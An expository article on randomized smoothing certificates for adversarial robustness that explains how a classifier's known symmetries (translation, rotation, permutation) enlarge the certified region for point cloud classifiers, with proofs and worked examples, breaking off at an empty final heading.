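# Randomized smoothing certificates that use a classifier's known symmetries

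## Randomized smoothing and invariant classifiers

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that a classifier's prediction stays the same under any small change to its input. It runs the classifier on many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. The larger the winning class's share of the vote, the further an adversary has to move the input to change the outcome. The method grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a neural network return the wrong class. Many defences against them withstood the attacks of their day but failed against stronger ones. Randomized smoothing instead gives a certificate, which is a proof that the prediction is the same for every input in a stated set.

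The usual certificate uses only how often the classifier returns each class under noise, but the classifier's designers often know more about it. For example, a network that sorts 3D scans into chairs and tables may be built to return the same class whichever way the object faces. In *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022) use such knowledge in the proof, and describe their work as the first to do so. The same noisy runs then support a guarantee over a larger set of inputs.

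### A point cloud under Gaussian noise

Their main example is the point cloud, a collection of points in space such as a laser scanner produces. A cloud of N points in D dimensions, where D is 2 or 3, is represented by an N × D matrix X with one row per point. The 3D clouds in their experiments have 1,024 points, so each input has 3,072 numbers.

An adversary adds a matrix Δ to the cloud X, producing the perturbed input X′ = X + Δ. The size of the change is the Frobenius norm ‖Δ‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of Δ. Moving one point by 0.4 is therefore the same size of change as moving each of 1,024 points by 0.0125.

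Smoothing starts from any classifier g, the base classifier. Choose a noise level σ, add to every entry of X an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and call the result Z. Run g on Z. Over the random draw, g returns each class with some probability. The smoothed classifier f returns the class with the highest probability. Call that class y* and its probability p. (Readers who go to the original papers should watch the letters, since some authors write f for the base classifier and g for the smoothed one.)

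Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if p is above one half, then f returns y* for every X′ with ‖Δ‖ < r, where

r = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of that distribution lies. The certified radius is r. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.8, then Φ⁻¹(0.8) ≈ 0.84 and r ≈ 0.42.

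The formula does not depend on how g works inside or on the number of points. A larger σ increases the certified radius for a given p, but heavier noise also makes the input harder to classify, which lowers p. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, after training each base classifier to handle noisy images. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of test images. Its certified accuracy, the share of images it both classified correctly and certified, was 49% for changes of size 0.5. Certifying against changes of size 3.0 required σ = 1.0, where plain accuracy fell to 44% and certified accuracy to 12%.

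### Where the radius comes from

The smoothed classifier keeps its answer at X′ if g returns y* on more than half of the noisy copies of X′, since no other class can then win the vote. One can sample g around X but not around every possible X′, so the proof minimizes the probability of returning y* around X′ over all classifiers h that return y* with probability at least p around X. Since g is one of these classifiers, its probability of returning y* around X′ is at least this minimum.

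The noise around X and the noise around X′ are two overlapping bell-shaped distributions. A candidate classifier has to return y* on a region that contains at least a share p of the distribution around X, and the worst candidate uses a region that contains as little as possible of the distribution around X′. We can build this region by adding inputs Z in order, starting where the density around X′ is lowest relative to the density around X, until the region contains exactly p of the distribution around X. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result from the theory of statistical tests, no other region that meets the requirement contains less of the distribution around X′.

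With Gaussian noise the ratio of the two densities at Z is

exp( ⟨Z − X, Δ⟩/σ² − ‖Δ‖²/(2σ²) ),

where ⟨A, B⟩ means: multiply matching entries of A and B and add up the products. The only part that varies with Z is ⟨Z − X, Δ⟩, a measure of how far Z lies from X in the direction of Δ. The worst-case classifier therefore returns y* on a half-space, that is, on everything to one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to Δ.

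The rest is arithmetic with one normal variable. Around X, the quantity ⟨Z − X, Δ⟩ has mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖Δ‖, so the boundary must lie at σ‖Δ‖Φ⁻¹(p) for the half-space to contain a share p. Around X′ the standard deviation is the same but the mean is ‖Δ‖², and the half-space contains only

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ‖/σ ).

This exceeds one half exactly when ‖Δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p), so the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.8, the worst-case classifier returns y* with probability 0.60 at distance 0.3, 0.50 at distance 0.42, and 0.44 at distance 0.5, where an adversary could succeed.

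Because the minimum is exact, the certificate is tight, meaning that no larger radius can be proved from p alone. Cohen and colleagues showed that for any Δ longer than r, some classifier has the same class probabilities at X but a different winning class at X + Δ. Earlier analyses of the same Gaussian noise, one of which used inequalities from differential privacy, had given smaller radii. A particular network may well be robust far beyond r, since the certificate uses only p. For a linear base classifier, however, smoothing leaves the classifier unchanged, and r equals the true distance to the decision boundary.

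The same votes can give a larger radius if we also use q, the probability of the second most likely class. The radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) lists beside the simpler formula. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.8 and q = 0.05, it is 0.62 instead of 0.42. Schuchardt and Günnemann use the simpler condition, p above one half, in their main text and extend their results to the version that uses both p and q in an appendix. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023), a later method for matrix-shaped data, also takes the least robust classifier among all those with the same probability of y* at X, and requires that classifier's probability of y* to stay above one half under every allowed change.

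### Estimating the probability from samples

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling in two rounds. The first round uses a small number of noisy copies, 100 in their experiments, to pick the candidate for y*. The second uses many more copies and counts how often g returns that class. A standard confidence bound for proportions turns this count into a lower bound on p, which replaces p in the formula for r. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains.

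The first round needs its own samples, because the bound would no longer hold at its stated confidence if the same samples were used both to choose the class and to estimate its probability. The radius is slightly smaller because it is computed from a lower bound on p. If the classifier assigns 8,000 of 10,000 copies to y*, the 99.9% lower bound on p is about 0.787. With σ = 0.5, the radius is then about 0.40, compared with 0.42 if p were known to be 0.8.

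With probability at least 99.9% over the random draws, the procedure either abstains or returns a radius that is correct for every change within it. The 99.9% does not mean that 99.9% of changes are harmless.

Sampling also limits the certified radius, however robust the classifier is. Even if g returned y* on every input, making the true radius infinite, the best lower bound on p from n samples at confidence 1 − α would be α^(1/n). Schuchardt and Günnemann use n = 10,000 and α = 0.001, which gives 0.9993, and Φ⁻¹(0.9993) is about 3.2. With these settings, the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.2σ, or 1.6 when σ = 0.5. Taking more samples raises this limit slowly, to about 3.8σ with 100,000 samples and 4.3σ with a million. Each sample requires a run of the network, and at 100,000 samples per image Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph on a single graphics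 card.

The certificate also applies to the ideal smoothed classifier f, which uses exact probabilities, but in practice one must estimate the vote from samples. Near the edge of the certified ball, an adversary can push the vote for y* down to just over one half. The true majority is still y*, but a procedure that abstains on close votes will then often return no answer.

### Groups, orbits and invariance

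Mathematicians describe symmetries with groups. A group is a set with a rule that combines any two elements into an element of the set. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must leave the others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. A group action specifies how each element t transforms an input X, written t∘X, so that applying t′ and then t has the same effect as applying their combination. The orbit of X is the set of all inputs that the group can turn X into. Every input belongs to exactly one orbit.

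The table shows three such actions on a cloud of two points in the plane, (0, 0) and (1, 0). Its last column gives the Frobenius norm of the change.

| Symmetry | What a group element does to X | Example | New cloud | ‖Δ‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | adds the same vector to every row | add (3, 2) | (3, 2), (4, 2) | 5.10 |
| Rotation | multiplies every row by the same rotation matrix | quarter turn about the origin | (0, 0), (0, 1) | 1.41 |
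| Permutation | reorders the rows | swap the two points | (1, 0), (0, 0) | 1.41 |

Under translation, the orbit of this cloud contains a copy of the pair at every position in the plane, always horizontal and with its points a distance of 1 apart. Under rotation, it contains every segment of length 1 that starts at the origin, and under permutation, it contains only two matrices. Translations, rotations and reflections are isometries, meaning that they preserve distances between points. A permutation leaves the object in place and changes only the order in which a file lists the points.

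A classifier g is invariant under a group if g(t∘X) = g(X) for every input X and every element t, or in other words if g returns a single class on each orbit. There are simple ways to build this in:

- **Translation.** Subtract the average of all points from each point before running the network. Two clouds that differ by a shift become the same matrix.
- **Rotation.** Compute the principal axes of the centred cloud, the directions in which its points spread most and least, and turn the cloud until these line up with the coordinate axes. An axis has no preferred sign, and two axes with equal spread have no preferred order, so several aligned poses are possible. Two of the three models that Schuchardt and Günnemann test run the network on all of them, 8 poses for a typical 3D cloud and 48 when spreads coincide, and average the class scores.
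- **Permutation.** Apply the same small network to each row separately and then pool, taking the maximum or the average over all points. The order of the rows drops out.

The black-box radius does not account for the classifier's symmetries. For example, shifting every point in a 1,024-point cloud by 0.1 in the same direction cannot change the output of a translation-invariant classifier. But this shift has norm ‖Δ‖ = 3.2, twice the largest radius that 10,000 samples can certify at σ = 0.5, even if the votes are unanimous.

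The mismatch arises because the worst-case classifier returns y* on a half-space. If Δ shifts the whole cloud to the right, then ⟨Z − X, Δ⟩ depends only on how far right the centre of the cloud Z lies, and the worst-case classifier returns y* for clouds whose centre is left of some line. No translation-invariant classifier can do this, so the proof allows for a classifier that the designer has already ruled out. The simplest fix, the orbit certificate, extends the certified region to include the orbit of every input in it.

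### White-box, black-box and gray-box certificates

Certificates differ in what they assume is known about the model. A white-box certificate analyses the weights and non-linearities of a specific network, for example by tracking through each layer the set of values that perturbed inputs could produce. Such methods need no sampling, but they depend closely on the architecture and have struggled to scale to large networks. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations. In 2022, Schuchardt and Günnemann found no white-box certificates for rotation-invariant models.

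A black-box certificate uses only the model's outputs on chosen inputs, and it holds for every model with the same class probabilities under noise. The standard example is the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). A certificate can use more information and still be black-box. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) smooths with one noise distribution and also queries the base classifier under others. Transformation-specific smoothing, which randomizes the angle of a rotation, is also black-box and is meant for classifiers whose predictions might change when the input is rotated.

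A gray-box certificate uses one known property of the model in addition to the black-box probabilities. Schuchardt and Günnemann introduced the term and also apply it to some earlier work, including two papers that use the gradient of the smoothed classifier, i.e. how steeply p changes as X moves. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, observed that the worst-case half-space has the steepest gradient that Gaussian smoothing permits for a given p. If the measured gradient is less steep, the half-space is ruled out, the worst-case classifier instead returns y* on a slab between two parallel boundaries, and the radius grows.

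How much the radius grows depends on the gradient. In the best case, where the gradient is zero, the radius for σ = 0.5 and p = 0.8 rises from 0.42 to about 0.63. The increase is far smaller for typical inputs, and errors in estimating the gradient reduce it further. Levine and colleagues report only marginal improvements on photographs and, since their certificate is tight, call this a fundamental negative result. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues independently derived the same kind of certificate in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020). They also found small gains for ordinary changes, but larger ones for changes confined to a single colour channel.

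It is debatable whether these two papers should be called gray-box. Mohapatra and colleagues describe their own setting as black-box, because they estimate the gradient from the same class labels that give p. That makes the gradient a weaker kind of extra knowledge than invariance. It has to be estimated from samples, with a margin of error, whereas invariance follows from the model's design and holds exactly, as long as the implementation is actually invariant.

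The graph-network examples are more closely related. A graph neural network predicts a label for each node of a network, such as a user or a web page, and each prediction depends only on a limited neighbourhood, the node's receptive field. Schuchardt, Günnemann and two co-authors used this in 2021 to certify many predictions at once, since a change outside a node's receptive field cannot affect its prediction. A 2022 paper by an overlapping group used the way such networks pass messages between nodes to certify them against an adversary who controls all the features of several nodes.

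## Extending a certified region along a symmetry

The orbit certificate requires the smoothed classifier f to have the symmetry, because the certificate applies to f's predictions. But designers build the symmetry into the base classifier g, and smoothing adds noise to the input before g classifies it. An invariant g does not guarantee an invariant f, so the argument must first address the noise.

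### Why Gaussian noise preserves the symmetry

When someone rotates a point cloud before classification, the noise is added after the rotation. If the noise were added first, the rotation would not affect g, because f is invariant to rotation. Schuchardt and Günnemann proved that the order does not affect the class probabilities when the noise is Gaussian with the same standard deviation in every entry.

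Let t be any rotation, reflection, translation or permutation under which g is invariant. The probability that g returns class y on noisy copies of t∘X is

p_y(t∘X) = ∫ 1[g(Z) = y] · C · exp( −‖Z − t∘X‖² / (2σ²) ) dZ.

Here 1[g(Z) = y] equals 1 where g returns y and 0 elsewhere, and C is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. Now write Z as t∘W, so that W is Z with the transformation undone, and integrate over W instead. Since g is invariant, g(t∘W) = g(W). Since t preserves distances, ‖t∘W − t∘X‖ = ‖W − X‖. Such a transformation also preserves volume, so dZ = dW. This leaves

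∫ 1[g(W) = y] · C · exp( −‖W − X‖² / (2σ²) ) dW = p_y(X).

Every class therefore has the same probability at X and at t∘X. So the same class wins the vote at every point of the orbit, with the same probability p and the same certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p).

The argument covers permutations because reordering the rows of two clouds in the same way reorders the squared differences between them without changing their sum. Schuchardt and Günnemann treated isometries and permutations in separate calculations. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) uses a single argument for all transformations that preserve the Frobenius distance. If g is invariant under both rotations and permutations, f is too, since one can undo the two transformations one after the other.

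The equality holds for the exact probabilities, but separate sampling runs at X and t∘X use different noise and will usually return slightly different counts.

Schuchardt and colleagues also give a condition that applies to any noise. The noise distribution around t∘X has to be what one gets by applying t to the noise distribution around X. Translations meet it easily. If the noise E has the same distribution whatever the input, then a noisy copy of a shifted cloud is just a shifted noisy copy. Permutations need a little more, and it is enough to draw the noise for each entry independently and in the same way. Rotations are the demanding case, as their list for spatial data shows:

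| Noise added to each coordinate | How the certificate measures a change | Symmetries that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | square root of the sum of squares | rotation, reflection, translation, permutation |
| Uniform on an interval | sum or maximum of absolute values | translation, permutation |
| Laplace (a two-sided exponential) | sum or maximum of absolute values | translation, permutation |

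Uniform noise on one point in the plane fills a square with sides parallel to the axes. If we rotate the point and its noise together by 45 degrees, the square stands on a corner, but fresh uniform noise around the rotated point fills an upright square. Laplace noise, which has diamond-shaped contours, also changes under this rotation. By the Herschel–Maxwell theorem, the Gaussian is the only noise with independent coordinates that looks the same after every rotation.

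### Noise that breaks the symmetry

Gaussian noise can also break a classifier's invariance if its spread differs between directions. For example, let the input be a single point in the plane, and let the base classifier g return "near" if the point lies within 1.2 of the origin and "far" otherwise, so that g is invariant under rotation. The smoothed classifier f uses noise with standard deviation 1 along the x-axis and 0 along the y-axis. At (1, 0), the noisy point stays within 1.2 of the origin if the noise falls between −2.2 and 0.2, which has probability 0.57, so f returns "near". At (0, 1), a quarter turn away, the noise has to fall between −0.66 and 0.66, which has probability 0.49, so f returns "far" and is not invariant under rotation.

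*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) uses a different noise level for each coordinate. The proof rescales the coordinates so that they all have the same noise level, applies the ordinary certificate, and scales back. The guarantee then holds for every perturbation Δ whose norm is below the usual radius after each entry is divided by its own noise level. For Gaussian noise, this region is an ellipsoid, which can reach much further in some directions than in others. However, the rescaling loses rotation invariance because it turns circles into ellipses, so a rotation of the original cloud is no longer a rotation in the rescaled coordinates.

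Uneven noise may break some of f's symmetries and preserve others. If the noise differs between the x-axis and the y-axis but is the same for all points, f stays invariant to translations, permutations and reflections that flip one axis. If the noise differs between points, for example with more on row 1 than on row 2, f stays invariant to rotations, reflections and translations but not to permutations, because listing the same points in another order would put the heavier noise on a different part of the object.

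Smoothing does not generally preserve symmetries that rescale the input, even when the Gaussian noise has the same variance in every coordinate. Suppose g does not depend on an object's size, so that g(sX) = g(X) for every s > 0. A noisy copy of sX is sX + E = s(X + E/s), and g gives it the same output as X + E/s. Therefore f at 2X returns what a smoothed classifier with half the noise standard deviation would return at X. This can differ from what f returns at X, and even when the two agree, their values of p will usually differ.

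One fix is to let the noise grow with the object, but the usual radius assumes the same σ at X and X′. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets σ depend on the input and proves that σΦ⁻¹(p) can still serve as a radius where σ is constant around the input. A σ exactly proportional to ‖X‖ is not constant around any input, but it could be rounded, for instance by doubling σ each time ‖X‖ passes a power of two. The smoothed classifier would then be invariant under scaling by 2, 4, 8 and so on, but not by 1.5, and the certificate would have to stop wherever σ jumps.

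### The orbit certificate

Suppose that a certificate guarantees f(Z) = y* for every Z in a set B, and that f is invariant under a group. Let X′ be an input that some group element t moves into B. Then

f(X′) = f(t∘X′) = y*.

The first equality holds because f is invariant, and the second holds by the certificate, which completes the proof. The extended region B̃ consists of all inputs that some group element maps into B. Since every group element has an inverse, B̃ is also the union of the orbits of the points in B.

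The proof does not depend on how B was certified. If the radius that uses the runner-up probability q is larger than the simple one, the larger ball extends in the same way. White-box certificates for PointNet, a network that is invariant under permutations of the points, also extend to every reordering of the cloud without extra computation. Extending the region a second time adds no new points, because B̃ already contains the full orbit of each of its members.

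For isometries and permutations, the region has a simple shape. If t preserves distances, it moves the ball of radius r around X onto the ball of radius r around t∘X. So B̃ is the union of equal balls centred on the points of X's orbit. One would get the same region by running the ordinary certificate separately at every point of the orbit, which for a continuous symmetry would take infinitely many runs. (Under a scaling symmetry the copies would differ in size, with a ball of radius 2r around 2X.)

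The confidence level carries over too. The 99.9% guarantee covers a single event, that the lower bound for p computed from this one set of samples is correct. If it is, all of B̃ is certified, so the 0.1% error probability doesn't have to be divided among the members of the orbit. *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a statistical guarantee on how many steps ahead one can trust a learned model of an environment. If the symmetry is exact, the model's prediction error is constant along each orbit, so a guarantee for one starting state holds for its whole orbit without further calibration data.

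*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) gives a related result for equivariant networks that does not use smoothing. The margin between classes and the norm of its gradient stay constant along an orbit, so the CLEVER score, which combines them to estimate the smallest change that alters the prediction, is constant too. The score is computed from sampled gradients, so it is an estimate and not a certificate in the sense used here. The paper also describes the resulting bounds as tighter, but constancy along the orbit shows only that they are equal there, and they could all be small.

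### Checking a particular input

Given X and a candidate X′, we need to know whether X′ lies in B̃. With a ball of radius r as the starting region, the test is

min over t of ‖t∘X′ − X‖ < r.

The left side is the distance that remains after moving X′ as close to X as the symmetry allows, which must be compared with the certified radius. I call this remaining distance the aligned distance; Schuchardt and colleagues call it the action-induced distance.

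They also show that the minimum of ‖t∘X′ − X‖ over all t is the natural choice of distance between X and X′, because it is the largest distance that gives the same value for X′ and t∘X′ and never exceeds the original distance. Any distance d with these two properties satisfies d(X, X′) = d(X, t∘X′) ≤ ‖t∘X′ − X‖ for every t, so it is at most the minimum. Under this minimum distance, B̃ is the ball of radius r around X.

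How hard the minimum is to compute depends on the group.

**Translations.** The best shift lines up the centres of the two clouds. Let Δ = X′ − X, and let Δ̄ be the average of the rows of Δ. The aligned distance is the Frobenius norm of Δ after subtracting Δ̄ from every row, and its square is ‖Δ‖² − N‖Δ̄‖².

Take two points on a line, X = (0, 1), and move them to X′ = (3, 4.2). The change is Δ = (3, 3.2), with norm 4.39. With r = 0.42, the black-box certificate has nothing to offer here. The average movement is 3.1, and subtracting it leaves (−0.1, 0.1), with norm 0.14. The prediction at X′ is certified. More generally, the test for this cloud depends only on the gap between the two points, which is 1 in X. A change of the gap by d leaves an aligned distance of d/√2, so the certificate covers every pair whose gap lies between 0.41 and 1.59, anywhere on the line. (Averages are right for the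 Frobenius norm. If the certificate measures a change by the sum of absolute values, as with Laplace noise, the best shift uses the median.)

**Rotations and reflections.** Here the problem is to find the matrix R that makes X′Rᵀ closest to X, which statisticians know as the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Expanding the square gives

‖X′Rᵀ − X‖² = ‖X′‖² + ‖X‖² − 2⟨X′Rᵀ, X⟩,

and only the last term depends on R. Compute the D × D matrix X′ᵀX and its singular value decomposition USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal matrices and S is diagonal with entries s₁ ≥ … ≥ s_D ≥ 0. The inner product ⟨X′Rᵀ, X⟩ is then a weighted sum of the s values, and the weights are the diagonal entries of the orthogonal matrix VᵀRU. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the best choice makes this matrix the identity, which gives R = VUᵀ and an inner product of s₁ + … + s_D.

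This R may include a reflection, which is the case when the determinant of VUᵀ is −1. If the classifier is invariant only under rotations, such an R is not allowed, and the best rotation gives the smallest singular value a weight of −1 instead of 1, so the sum becomes s₁ + … + s_{D−1} − s_D. For a cloud of 1,024 points in three dimensions, the decomposition is of a 3 × 3 matrix, so the test takes almost no computation.

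For example, if the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) move to (0, 1.1) and (0, −1), the change has norm 2.05. The singular values of X′ᵀX are 2.1 and 0, and the squared norms of the clouds are 2.21 and 2, so the squared aligned distance is 2.21 + 2 − 2 × 2.1 = 0.01 and the aligned distance is 0.1. A quarter turn back gives the same distance, since it puts the first point at (1.1, 0) and the second where it started. X′ therefore passes the test at r = 0.42.

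The determinant matters for shapes that differ from their mirror image. Let X consist of (2, 0) and (0, 1), and let X′ be its reflection, (2, 0) and (0, −1). The singular values are 4 and 1, and both squared norms are 5. With reflections allowed, the squared distance is 5 + 5 − 2 × 5 = 0. With rotations only, it is 5 + 5 − 2 × 3 = 4, so the aligned distance is 2. The raw distance is also 2, so no rotation in the plane brings the clouds closer. In three dimensions, a half turn about the x-axis would turn one cloud into the other, and the formula also gives a distance of 0, since the smallest of the three singular values would be 0.

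Which version applies depends on how the model achieves its invariance. Two of Schuchardt and Günnemann's three models average over all 8 poses, including the mirrored ones, so they return the same class for a point cloud and its reflection. The third considers only poses that a rotation can produce, so it needs the correction.

To align two clouds under both rotation and translation, we can centre both and then solve the rotation problem, because for any fixed rotation the best shift lines up the centres. Without centring, the alignment can be badly wrong for clouds far from the origin, since the best rotation then mostly points the two centres in the same direction and depends little on the clouds' shapes. In the quarter-turn example, centring X′ moves its points to (0, 1.05) and (0, −1.05), and the aligned distance falls from 0.1 to 0.07.

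**Permutations.** The best permutation pairs each point of X′ with a point of X so that the sum of squared distances within the pairs is as small as possible. Finding it is a matching problem on an N × N table of squared distances, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly in polynomial time. Suppose X lists three points on a line at 0, 1 and 2, and X′ lists 2.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The raw distance is 2.54. Pairing 0.1 with 0, 0.9 with 1 and 2.1 with 2 reduces it to 0.17.

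Schuchardt and colleagues certified two networks, PointNet and DGCNN, against this distance on ModelNet40, a standard collection of 3D object models in 40 categories. Both networks ignore the order of the points. With σ = 0.2, both smoothed models classified more than 80% of the test clouds correctly, and DGCNN had considerably higher certified accuracy. The smoothing and the radius are the same as in ordinary randomized smoothing, but the radius now limits the distance after the best pairing of points instead of the distance between points paired in the order they are listed.

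A classifier may be invariant under permutations, rotations and translations at once. Finding the combination of these that brings one point cloud closest to another is known as point cloud registration, and there is no efficient exact method for it. If the pairing of points is known, centring both clouds and computing a singular value decomposition gives the best rotation and translation, and if the rotation and translation are known, the Hungarian algorithm gives the best pairing. Alternating between these two steps never increases the distance, but it can stop before reaching the smallest one. For example, if an elongated object has been rotated by almost half a turn, the first pairing will match its head with the other cloud's tail, and the best motion for that pairing will barely move it.

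Any transformation t with ‖t∘X′ − X‖ < r proves that X′ lies in B̃, even if another transformation would bring X′ closer to X. An approximate search is therefore sound, but it can miss inputs that the certificate covers. If the search stops at a distance of 0.6 and r is 0.42, the result is inconclusive, since the true minimum might be 0.1. Starting the search from many poses and keeping the best result reduces the number of misses. Misses do not affect the guarantee, because f returns y* at every input in B̃ whether or not anyone can show that the input belongs there. The problem is harder for graphs, since deciding whether two graphs are within a given number of edge changes of each other, up to relabelling, is NP-hard.

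### A larger region with the same radius

The certified radius, meaning the radius of the largest ball around X inside the certified region, does not grow, even though the region can grow enormously.

To see why, enlarge the cloud, so that X′ = (1 + c)X for some c > 0. Rotations, reflections and permutations do not change the norm of a cloud, so none of them can bring X′ closer to X than the difference between the two norms, which is c‖X‖. This is also the raw distance. An adversary who enlarges the object gets exactly the treatment that the black-box certificate would give. Clouds in the ModelNet40 test set have an average norm of 19.17, and for a cloud of that size, r = 0.42 allows an enlargement of about 2.2% with or without the orbit certificate. For translations, the same holds for any Δ whose rows average to zero, such as moving one point left and another right by the same amount. (The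 only exception is a cloud with a single point, where a translation-invariant classifier is constant anyway.)

Certified accuracy against all changes up to a given norm therefore stays the same. Most papers on smoothing plot it against ‖Δ‖, and on such a plot the curves with and without the extension are identical. An adversary limited to perturbations of a given norm has no reason to use any of that norm to shift or turn the object.

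The orbit certificate does not help much against random noise either. A 1,024-point cloud can change in 3,072 directions, and translations account for 3 of these and small rotations for another 3. A random perturbation spreads evenly over all directions, so alignment removes about 6/3,072, or 0.2%, of its squared norm. A random perturbation of norm 0.42 still has a norm of about 0.4196 after alignment.

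The gain comes entirely from perturbations with a large component along the symmetry. These are common in practice, because a scanner may be placed elsewhere or an object may face another way. The uniform shift by 0.1 in the previous section had norm 3.2, but its aligned distance is 0, so the orbit certificate covers it, even when combined with a further change of norm below r.

### Continuous and finite groups

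How much the region grows depends on whether the symmetry is continuous or finite, and translations enlarge it the most. In the example with two points on a line, each input is a pair of numbers, and the black-box region is a disc of radius 0.42 around (0, 1). Sliding the disc along the direction (1, 1) produces an infinite strip of width 0.84. The area grows from 0.55 to infinity, so Schuchardt and Günnemann describe the gain in volume for translations as infinite.

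Rotations increase the certified volume by a finite factor, since the orbit of a cloud under rotation is bounded. For the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the orbit is a circle of radius √2 in the four-dimensional input space, and B̃ is a tube of radius 0.42 around this circle, with about 18 times the volume of the original ball.

Under a finite group, B̃ is a finite collection of balls. For permutations of the pair (0, 1), B̃ consists of two discs, centred at (0, 1) and (1, 0). Their centres are 1.41 apart, so at r = 0.42 the discs do not touch. The certified area exactly doubles, but B̃ does not include the points between the discs. If r is above 0.71, the discs overlap and the area less than doubles.

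Continuous and finite groups differ most clearly for small perturbations. Under a continuous group, even a small change can have a part along the orbit, and that part doesn't count toward the aligned distance. Under a finite group, let d be the distance from X to the nearest other point of its orbit. Any change smaller than d/2 leaves X′ closer to X than to any other point of the orbit, so the aligned distance equals the raw distance and the symmetry has no effect. In the example, d/2 is 0.71 for the pair (0, 1), so permutation invariance has no effect on perturbations smaller than that.

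The extended region also includes large reorderings, which lie far outside the original ball. A cloud of 1,024 distinct points has 1,024! orderings, a number with 2,640 digits, and the extended region has a ball around each. Randomly shuffling the rows of a centred cloud of norm 19.17 moves it a distance of about 27, while the black-box radius at σ = 0.5 cannot exceed 1.6. Some of the new balls add little, because swapping two points that lie 0.05 apart moves the cloud by only 0.07, and the new ball almost coincides with the old one.

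Two symmetries can also have the same effect on a particular input. For the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), swapping the two rows is the same as a half turn. If a classifier is already invariant under rotation, permutation invariance does not extend its certified region at this point cloud. It does extend the region at (2, 0) and (0, 1), because no rotation swaps those points.

In all of these cases, the proof uses the symmetry only after computing the ball. Using the symmetry from the start, in the search for the worst-case classifier, gives a larger region for rotations but the same region for translations.

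## The best possible certificate, and the case of translations

The orbit certificate starts from a ball whose proof also covers classifiers without the symmetry. A proof that considers only classifiers with the symmetry might certify more inputs. Schuchardt and Günnemann derived the largest set of inputs that any such proof can certify.

### Tightness as an optimization

Fix the clean input X, the perturbed input X′, the noise level σ and the probability p. Consider every classifier h that meets two conditions:

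- on noisy copies of X, h returns y* with probability at least p;
- h is invariant, so it returns a single class on each orbit.

Let m be the smallest probability of y* at X′ that any of these classifiers attains:

m = min over h of Pr[h(Z) = y*], where Z is a noisy copy of X′.

The base classifier g meets both conditions, so the smoothed classifier returns y* at X′ whenever m is above one half. A gray-box certificate is tight if it certifies every X′ for which m is above one half.

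No proof can do better from the same information. Suppose m is below one half. Take a classifier that attains m, and let it return one fixed other class wherever it does not return y*. This classifier is invariant and returns y* with probability at least p around X, but the other class wins the vote at X′. The proof's assumptions allow g to be this classifier, so a certificate that covered X′ would be wrong for some model.

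The black-box minimum, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ‖/σ), uses only the condition on p. Adding the invariance condition removes candidates, and a minimum over fewer candidates cannot be lower. The orbit certificate also gives a lower bound on m. If h is invariant, noisy copies of X′ and of t∘X′ give y* with the same probability, so the black-box bound at t∘X′ holds at X′ too. The best choice of t gives Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where d is the aligned distance. The four quantities are therefore ordered:

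black-box bound ≤ orbit bound ≤ m ≤ probability of y* for g at X′.

The orbit certificate is tight if the orbit bound equals m for every X′. Whether it does depends on the group.

### One representative per orbit

The invariance condition complicates the minimization because it links the values of h at infinitely many inputs. Schuchardt and Günnemann remove the condition with a canonical map γ, which sends all members of an orbit to one fixed member of that orbit, called the representative.

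One canonical map for translations subtracts the first row from every row, which moves the first point to the origin. Subtracting the average row works equally well. For rotations in the plane, a canonical map can turn the cloud until its first point lies on the positive horizontal axis. The representative is undetermined if the first point is at the origin, but Gaussian noise puts it there with probability zero. For permutations, sorting the rows gives a canonical map.

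An invariant classifier satisfies h(Z) = h(γ(Z)), because Z and γ(Z) share an orbit. In the other direction, we can assign a class to each representative in any way we like and give every other input the class of its representative. The result is always invariant. Choosing an invariant classifier therefore amounts to choosing one class per representative with no further restriction, and the minimization becomes

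min over all functions h of Pr[h(γ(Z)) = y*] around X′, subject to Pr[h(γ(Z)) = y*] ≥ p around X.

The canonical map in the proof does not have to match how the model achieves invariance. For example, the model may align principal axes while the proof uses the first point, because both describe the same orbits and m depends only on the orbits.

As an invented example, suppose noise can produce only four inputs, forming two orbits of two inputs each, and p = 0.6.

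| Noisy input | Orbit | Probability around X | Probability around X′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | A | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| a₂ | A | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| b₁ | B | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| b₂ | B | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Without invariance, the worst classifier returns y* on a₁ and b₁. These have probability 0.80 around X but only 0.25 around X′, so the vote changes. An invariant classifier must return y* on all of an orbit or none of it. Orbit B alone has probability 0.40 around X, which is too little, so the worst invariant classifier returns y* on orbit A. That orbit has probability 0.60 around X and 0.55 around X′, so the prediction at X′ stays the same. The noise distributions around X and X′ differ mostly in how they divide probability within each orbit, which cannot affect an invariant classifier's vote.

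### The worst-case invariant classifier

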